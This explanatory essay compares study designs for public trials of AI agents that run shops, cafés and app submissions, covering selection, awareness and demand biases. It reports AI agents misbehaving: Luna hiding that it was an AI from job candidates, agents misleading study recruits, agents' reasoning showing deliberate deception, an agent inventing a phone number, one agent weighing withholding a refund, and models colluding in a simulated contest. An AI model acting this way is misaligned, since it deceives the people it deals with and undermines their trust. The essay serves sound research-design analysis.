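The law protects businesses less from their chatbots' honest mistakes than from customers' obvious tricks. Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website. Hinojosa argues that courts should apply the rule of apparent authority, which binds a business if it leads a reasonable customer to believe that its agent may make a promise. Under this rule, someone who relies on a chatbot's account of the refund policy has a good claim, much stronger than that of someone who spends an hour talking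 a chatbot into an 80 percent discount. Liability rules may therefore mean that businesses lose less money to manipulation but more to ordinary errors.

These safeguards work when someone can check the agent's promise before the loss occurs, without relying on the agent's word. They fail when the agent can complete the transaction itself. Freysa could send its cryptocurrency to the winner, and nobody can cancel a snack order after the snack has been eaten. Refund rules also can't help the person whose e-mails an agent leaked in *Agents of Chaos*.

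Taco Bell plans to coach its teams on when to use the voice system and when to monitor it or take over. If an employee takes over every strange order, the restaurant loses little food to pranksters but saves less on wages, and a customer who only wants to speak to a human can easily do so by ordering something strange.

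## Study designs that reduce or measure the bias

Until companies publish how often ordinary customers try to trick their AI agents, anyone running a public trial has to deal with unrepresentative counterparties in its design. The available designs address different biases and have different drawbacks.

| Design | Selection | Awareness | Incentives | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't tell people about the trial | Removes it if they belong to the target population | Removes it | Removes it if the stakes are normal | People give their time without agreeing to |
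| Vary at random what customers know | No help | Measures it | No help | Many customers |
| Give invited attackers a separate shop | Removes much of it | No help | Separates prize hunters from customers | A second shop or a copy |
| Wait until the novelty fades | Reduces it | Reduces it | No help | Months of rent and wages |
| Sort conversations by intent | Measures it | No help | No help | Reading time and wrong labels |
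| Ask people what they suspected | No help | Measures it | No help | Missing or dishonest answers |
| Push people's expectations both ways | No help | Limits one part of it | No help | Thousands of customers |
| Simulate the customers | The designer decides | The designer decides | The designer decides | Wrong assumptions |

### The App Store test

When Kapoor and colleagues tested an app-building agent, Apple's reviewers didn't know about the trial. Running on Claude Opus 4.6, the agent wrote a simple breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, filled in Apple's forms and submitted the app, all within 45 minutes. It then checked for a decision every five minutes until one came ten days later. Building and submitting the app cost about $25, and the checking raised the total to about $1,000. The team had rehearsed twice without involving the reviewers.

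This design deals with all three biases. The team had no say in who reviewed the app. The reviewers had their usual reasons to reject a bad app, and no reason to help an experiment or try to break it. Four weeks before publishing, the team told Apple's product security staff what it had done, much as security researchers give a company advance warning of a flaw.

One approval is weak evidence of the approval rate, however. Even if Apple rejected 95 percent of such apps, a single submission would get through one time in twenty. Twenty approvals out of twenty would put the rate above about 86 percent (with 95 percent confidence), but the team would then have sent Apple 20 apps made only for a test, creating on a small scale the spam it wanted to warn about. When participants are unwitting, a more precise estimate takes more of their time. The reviewers also raised no objections, so the trial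 couldn't show how the agent would have responded to objections.

Luna, the agent that manages Andon Market, also dealt with people who didn't know it was an AI, but it decided whom to tell. Saporiti reports in *Andon Market, the shop run by an artificial intelligence* that Luna offered jobs to half of the candidates after interviews of 5 to 15 minutes in which it did most of the talking. It admitted to being an AI only when pressed, for instance when a candidate asked it to turn on its camera. It was no more open with suppliers of prints and catering. A worker at the shop told Sources that Luna revealed it was an AI towards the end of her interview, which she found jarring.

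This was a poor design for studying how people treat an AI they take for a human. Some of the candidates who found out about the AI had asked awkward questions, so they may have differed from the others in more than what they knew. The secrecy also affected the wrong people. A job applicant has a strong interest in knowing who her manager will be, while an Apple reviewer loses a few minutes at most. Keeping shoppers unaware would have been more useful for measuring demand, but they could read about the AI in the newspapers because the press release for local media mentioned it.

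### When secrecy does harm

The best-known covert experiment with AI took place on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 undisclosed AI-written comments there, which the forum's rules forbade. Some accounts posed as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor, and the AI tailored some arguments to personal details it had inferred from people's earlier posts. After the forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, Reddit threatened legal action and the researchers gave up their plan to publish.

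Judged only by the three biases, the forum experiment had an excellent design, because its participants were real members arguing for their usual reasons. The researchers argued that they could not have done the study openly. But they invented traumatic histories to influence people's views on personal subjects, which is a much greater deception than not telling users that an app is a test. The experiment would also be hard to repeat, because members now have reason to suspect any persuasive stranger.

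Agents can also mislead people in a study meant to be open. When the AI Village's agents recruited 39 people for their own experiment, the organisers had to stop them from unintentionally misleading participants about payment and ethics board approval. After the agents' unsolicited e-mails annoyed people, AI Village told them not to send any more. This made the selection bias worse, because the agents now deal mostly with their own audience.

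In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) criticises Andon Labs for wasting people's time. Its AI agent, Mona, applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit with a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent the sketch back for revision. Mona also sent suppliers e-mails with the subject "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change its mistaken orders. Neither the police nor the suppliers had agreed to take part in the experiment. Disclosing that Mona was an AI would not have saved their time, since a police officer who knows that an AI drew the sketch still has to deal with it.

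Willison wants a human to check any outgoing action that affects other people. A trial can do this and still measure the agent's mistakes if the organisers record every message the agent tries to send and count the ones they block. They would not see how outsiders would have replied to the blocked messages, and the café would look better run than it was, but that seems a small loss when the message is a useless sketch.

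### Telling people about the AI but not the study

In the EU, researchers can no longer freely choose whether to reveal the AI, because Article 50 of the AI Act requires disclosure. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* lists AI agents among the systems covered and explains that the Act also applies to providers outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU. According to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*, the disclosure must come at the first interaction at the latest, so an agent that disclosed it was an AI only at the end of a job interview would probably break the rule.

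The EU AI Act doesn't require disclosure where it is obvious that the other side is an AI, but William Fry's *AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations* says the Commission reads this exception narrowly. Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text*, which discusses a draft of the Commission's guidelines, says an agent must also identify itself to third parties it meets while carrying out a task. That would include a café's suppliers.

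Companies that ignore Article 50 risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (William Fry, *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published*, 2026). The guidelines are not binding. In July the European Commission (2026) approved only their content and postponed formal adoption until all the translations were ready. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research. It also exempts testing before a product goes on the market, unless the tests take place in real-world conditions. A shop that sells coffee to the public through a commercial model would struggle to rely on either exemption.

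The Slovenian regulator AKOS lists four conditions for the disclosure duty to apply, one of which is that the system is intended to interact with people. A guest in Stockholm who orders from a barista isn't interacting with Mona, the agent that manages the café, so the café may not have to tell her about Mona. If so, a company can still lawfully study unaware customers by putting human staff between them and the agent. But those customers can't haggle with the agent, so this design only helps to measure profit.

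Article 50 requires that people know they are dealing with an AI, but not that they are in a study. However, universities usually need approval from an ethics board, which often insists on consent, and data protection law requires a business to tell customers what it does with records of their conversations. A retailer may often satisfy both Article 50 and data protection law by telling customers that an AI serves them and that the company analyses the chats to improve the service, without using the word "experiment".

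Telling customers about the AI but not the experiment is the most useful design for a company that plans to use agents openly, because its future customers will know about the AI and won't be in an experiment. The design works best where AI service is already common, such as in the chat window on a retailer's website. In a city's first AI-run shop, customers will guess that they are in an experiment or learn about it from the news.

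### Varying what customers know

Organisers who don't want to hide the study can measure how much knowing about it changes customers' behaviour. They tell every customer that an AI runs the shop, and tell a randomly chosen half that it is also an experiment. If 4 percent of that half try to trick the agent, compared with 2 percent of the rest, knowing about the experiment has doubled the share of customers who try. The comparison doesn't measure selection bias, because both halves come from the same unusual crowd.

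Detecting a difference between small percentages takes many customers. Each half of the experiment would need about 1,140 customers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between 2 and 4 percent. Andon Market had made 512 sales by 22 June, according to figures its co-founder showed in a conference talk (Petersson (2026), in *Vending-Bench*). That is about seven a day since it opened, so the experiment would take about 11 months there. If the effect is large in an office shop, about 80 customers in each half would be enough to tell 20 percent from 40.

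If only half the customers in an office were told about the experiment, the other half would soon hear about it from them. Organisers can avoid this by randomising whole offices, but they then need many offices, because any two may differ for reasons unrelated to the experiment. Comparisons between agents have the same problem. Petersson says it is hard to tell whether GPT-5.5 runs the Stockholm café better than Gemini did, partly because Gemini was running it during the rush that followed the first newspaper reports. If Andon Labs had switched between the two models in randomly chosen weeks, both would have handled part of the rush.

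### Separate shops for customers and attackers

Organisers can also invite attackers openly but give them a separate shop. Ordinary customers then aren't affected when a journalist sets every price to zero, and the organisers know which losses came from which group. They can report the profit per ordinary customer and the loss per attacker, so that readers can work out the profit for whatever share of attackers they expect. The ordinary customers may still be unrepresentative, so the organisers still have to open their shop somewhere other than an AI company.

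The second shop can be a simulation. Petersson describes how Andon Labs copies a running business, including the agent's entire history, and then continues the copy in simulation. The company tried this with its AI-run radio stations after a Gemini agent played a listener's request for "Erika", a marching song of the Nazi-era German army. Andon Labs replayed the request 25 times to each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90 percent of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 always refused.

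The four models faced an identical request, so the gap between them did not come from the listeners. A model with no failures in 25 trials could still have a failure rate of up to about 11 percent. The replays also don't show how many listeners would make such a request. Petersson reports that agents in these copies are much less likely to suspect a simulation, at least in the first few turns. After that, simulated people have to take over the conversation, so the method suits a single request better than a story built up over 140 messages.

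### Waiting until the novelty fades

If curious visitors come once and then lose interest, organisers can exclude the first few months of data. Andon Market shows some signs of this decline. The shop had taken $17,194 by 22 June, or roughly $235 a day. It had taken about $25,000 after four months, which works out to roughly $160 a day after 22 June, although an unreliable employee who left the shop closed for hours at a time may have contributed to the drop. There were no customers during one visit reported in September, according to the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

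Waiting for the novelty to wear off can remove the curious visitors but leave too few ordinary ones to study. It also costs months of rent, during which the company will probably change the model. Waiting can also make an agent look harder to manipulate than it is, because testers get bored, as Anthropic's staff did, and stop attacking it.

A long record covers only the customers who kept coming. Organisers who study only these customers can't learn why the others left, and bad service may have driven away the ordinary ones first. GPT-5.5 made a similar mistake at the café when Andon Labs asked it to justify the opening hours. It concluded that the current hours were the best because all of the café's sales fell within them, though the café had never opened at any other time.

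### Sorting conversations by intent

With only one shop, organisers can still sort the customers afterwards by reading the logs. Two people read each customer's messages and label the conversation as, for example, an ordinary request, curiosity, help or an attempted trick. They shouldn't see the agent's replies, because a request looks more like a trick once you know it cost the shop $500. The organisers then report sales, discounts and losses for each label.

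Some cases are easy to label, such as the customer who e-mailed Mona claiming to have received a 99 percent discount and asking how to use it. Mona, then running on Gemini, responded positively and explained that the baristas could change the price at the till. It is harder to label a later case in which an influencer offered to advertise the café to 17,000 followers in return for something free. Mona, by then running on GPT-5.5, refused. Petersson thought the offer was probably worth accepting, but a stricter reader might call it an attempt to exploit the agent. Organisers should therefore publish their labelling rules, along with some disputed examples.

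Large trials need software to identify tricks, and its errors matter most when tricks are rare. AI Village's organisers reviewed 109,000 summaries of their agents' reasoning for signs of deliberate deception and found 64 cases. A classifier that wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of the innocent summaries would have produced about 109 false alarms, so most of the summaries it flagged would have been innocent.

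If organisers know how often the software errs, because they have checked a random sample by hand, they can correct the total:

true share of tricks = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose the software flags 6.7 percent of conversations, catches 90 percent of real tricks and wrongly flags 5 percent of everything else. The true share of conversations containing tricks is then (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 2 percent. The debate about hostile testers lacks such figures from ordinary businesses. Figures from a public trial describe only that trial, because the software gives the same label to a customer who became a tester when she heard about the experiment and one who tests every AI she meets.

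Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing logs so that outsiders can find what the organisers missed, and they published their own. They had noticed only in a later round of review that the agent had invented a telephone number. A shop can't publish its logs as freely, because they contain customers' private messages. It could publish the counts for each label and let outside researchers check a sample in confidence.

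### Asking people what they suspected

*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether people and AI agents fall for manipulative web design, includes a simple check on awareness. The study used a browser extension to plant tricks such as preselected extras, confusing double negatives and hidden fees in real shopping sites. The 29 human participants each worked through 10 to 20 shopping tasks. They knew that they were in a "simulated online shopping experiment", but not what it was about.

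Afterwards, before explaining the study's purpose and what they had done, the researchers asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual and why there had been so many pop-ups and offers. Twenty-five participants thought the tricks came from the websites. Four suspected the researchers, one because the pop-ups looked similar from site to site. An ethics board had approved the study in advance.

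Guo and colleagues conclude that participants probably behaved much as they do on real websites. The interviews support the narrower conclusion that most people did not recognise the tricks as planted. Participants still knew that they were in a study, sat in a university room with a borrowed laptop and bought what the researchers told them to. One participant, who was very conscious of being in a study, said the pop-ups were otherwise realistic enough to ignore. The sample was also small and young, with a median age of 25. Four of the 29 participants became suspicious, which is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 5 to 31 percent.

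The same questions would be easy to ask in an agent's shop. A short form after the purchase could ask whether anything seemed unusual, then who the customer thinks runs the shop, and finally whether she thought anyone was studying it. That question should come last because it suggests its own answer. Organisers should compare the suspicious customers with the rest rather than discard them, since people who notice an experiment may also be better at noticing that the agent is gullible. The form would probably miss people who steal from the shop.

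### Putting limits on demand effects

De Quidt and colleagues, who consider typical demand effects modest, proposed a way to estimate how large they could be. Researchers push one randomly chosen group of participants toward one response and another group toward the opposite response. The behavior of people who gave no thought to the researchers' wishes should fall between the two results.

This works only if the researchers' push never moves people in the opposite direction and is at least as strong as the hints the study already gives. De Quidt and colleagues used a weak message, saying they expected participants to do more (or less) of something than normal, and a strong one, saying participants would do them a favour by doing so. Across 11 classic tasks, results under the two weak messages differed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations, less than the 0.23 to 1.06 mentioned earlier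 for the strong ones. If spending in a shop had a standard deviation of $5, the difference would be 65 cents for the weak messages and between $1.15 and $5.30 for the strong ones.

A shop could adapt the method by giving each new customer one of five notes at random. All five say that an AI runs the shop as an experiment, and four also include a message about testing the agent. The results below are invented and use the earlier figures of a $2 profit per ordinary customer and a $30 loss per tester.

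| Message added to the note | Share who test the agent | Profit per 100 customers |
|---|---|---|
| "You will do us a favour if you don't test the agent" | 1% | $168 |
| "We expect you to test the agent less than most people do" | 3% | $104 |
| None | 4% | $72 |
| "We expect you to test the agent more than most people do" | 5% | $40 |
| "You will do us a favour if you test the agent" | 20% | −$440 |

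If the shop otherwise gives customers only faint hints of what the organisers want, the weak messages set the limits. Profit without any demand effect would then be between $40 and $104, so the shop would make money at either limit. At Anthropic, where staff knew that their employer wanted to find out how its models fail, the existing hints were probably closer to the strong messages. The limits would then be −$440 and $168, so the shop could be making or losing money. The method also needs many customers, about 1,500 per note to tell 3 percent from 5 percent.

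Using opposite messages to set limits on the share of customers who test the agent fails when some people do the opposite of what the organisers ask. Suppose each message goes to 100 customers, of whom 80 are obliging and 20 are contrary. When asked to test the agent, 15 of the obliging customers do so and none of the contrary ones do. When asked not to, none of the obliging customers test it, but 15 of the contrary ones do. Both limits are then 15 percent, so the organisers conclude that demand effects don't exist, even though the share might have been 4 percent without any message. Organisers could look for contrary customers by giving the same people opposite messages on different visits, though a committed saboteur might notice this too.

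Someone who only wants free drinks may ignore both messages. The limits will then be narrow and correct, but the shop will still lose the drinks because the notes don't change anyone's incentives. The notes also don't reduce an audience effect, since colleagues will laugh at a good trick whatever the organisers ask for.

### Simulated customers

A simulation has no human customers who could react to being studied. In the original version of *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a simulated vending machine. For each product, the language model GPT-4o chooses a normal price, the number sold per day at that price, and how strongly sales respond to price changes. The program then adjusts the day's sales for the weekday, the month, the weather and the variety on offer, and adds random noise. If a drink normally costs $2 and each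 1 percent increase in price cuts sales by 1.5 percent, a price of $2.40 would cut them by about 30 percent.

Researchers can repeat a simulated test as often as they can afford, so they can measure how much results vary by chance, which a single real shop can't show. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and found large differences between runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218, but its worst run ended with $476, less than it had started with. In one run it acted as though its stock had arrived when it hadn't, decided to close the business and tried to contact the FBI about the daily fee. Mischievous customers can't explain this failure, because nobody had provoked the model.

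The disadvantage is that the agent can only learn what the designers and GPT-4o believed about customers. In its best run, Claude noticed that it sold more at weekends, which was true because the designers had written it into the program. The simulated customers also could not speak, so they never asked for a tungsten cube or claimed to have lost their food stamps. Nobody could therefore have used the simulation to predict how Claudius would lose money at Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a later version that includes dishonest suppliers and builds on lessons from real deployments.

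Replacing people with simulations removes human reactions to the agent, but it can also change how the agent behaves. In a later simulation, Claude Fable 5 considered not paying a refund because the customer was only simulated. It was correct that the customer was simulated, so the result is hard to interpret, since the same agent might have paid a real person.

A high score in a simulation does not predict profit in a real shop. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished an August 2026 contest between simulated vending machines with an average balance of $11,182. At the time, a real shop run by Claude models in San Francisco was losing money. The shop's customers are only one possible reason for the difference, because it also had to pay rent and wages.

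Researchers could at least find out how much a result depends on one designer's assumptions by testing the same agent in several simulations. *AutoVend* (2026) lists several newer ones by other teams, including a supermarket and a group of online stores that share a warehouse. An agent that does well in all of them is less likely to owe its success to one designer's idea of a customer. Within one simulation, researchers could make 1, 5 or 20 percent of the customers hostile and publish the agent's profit at each level.
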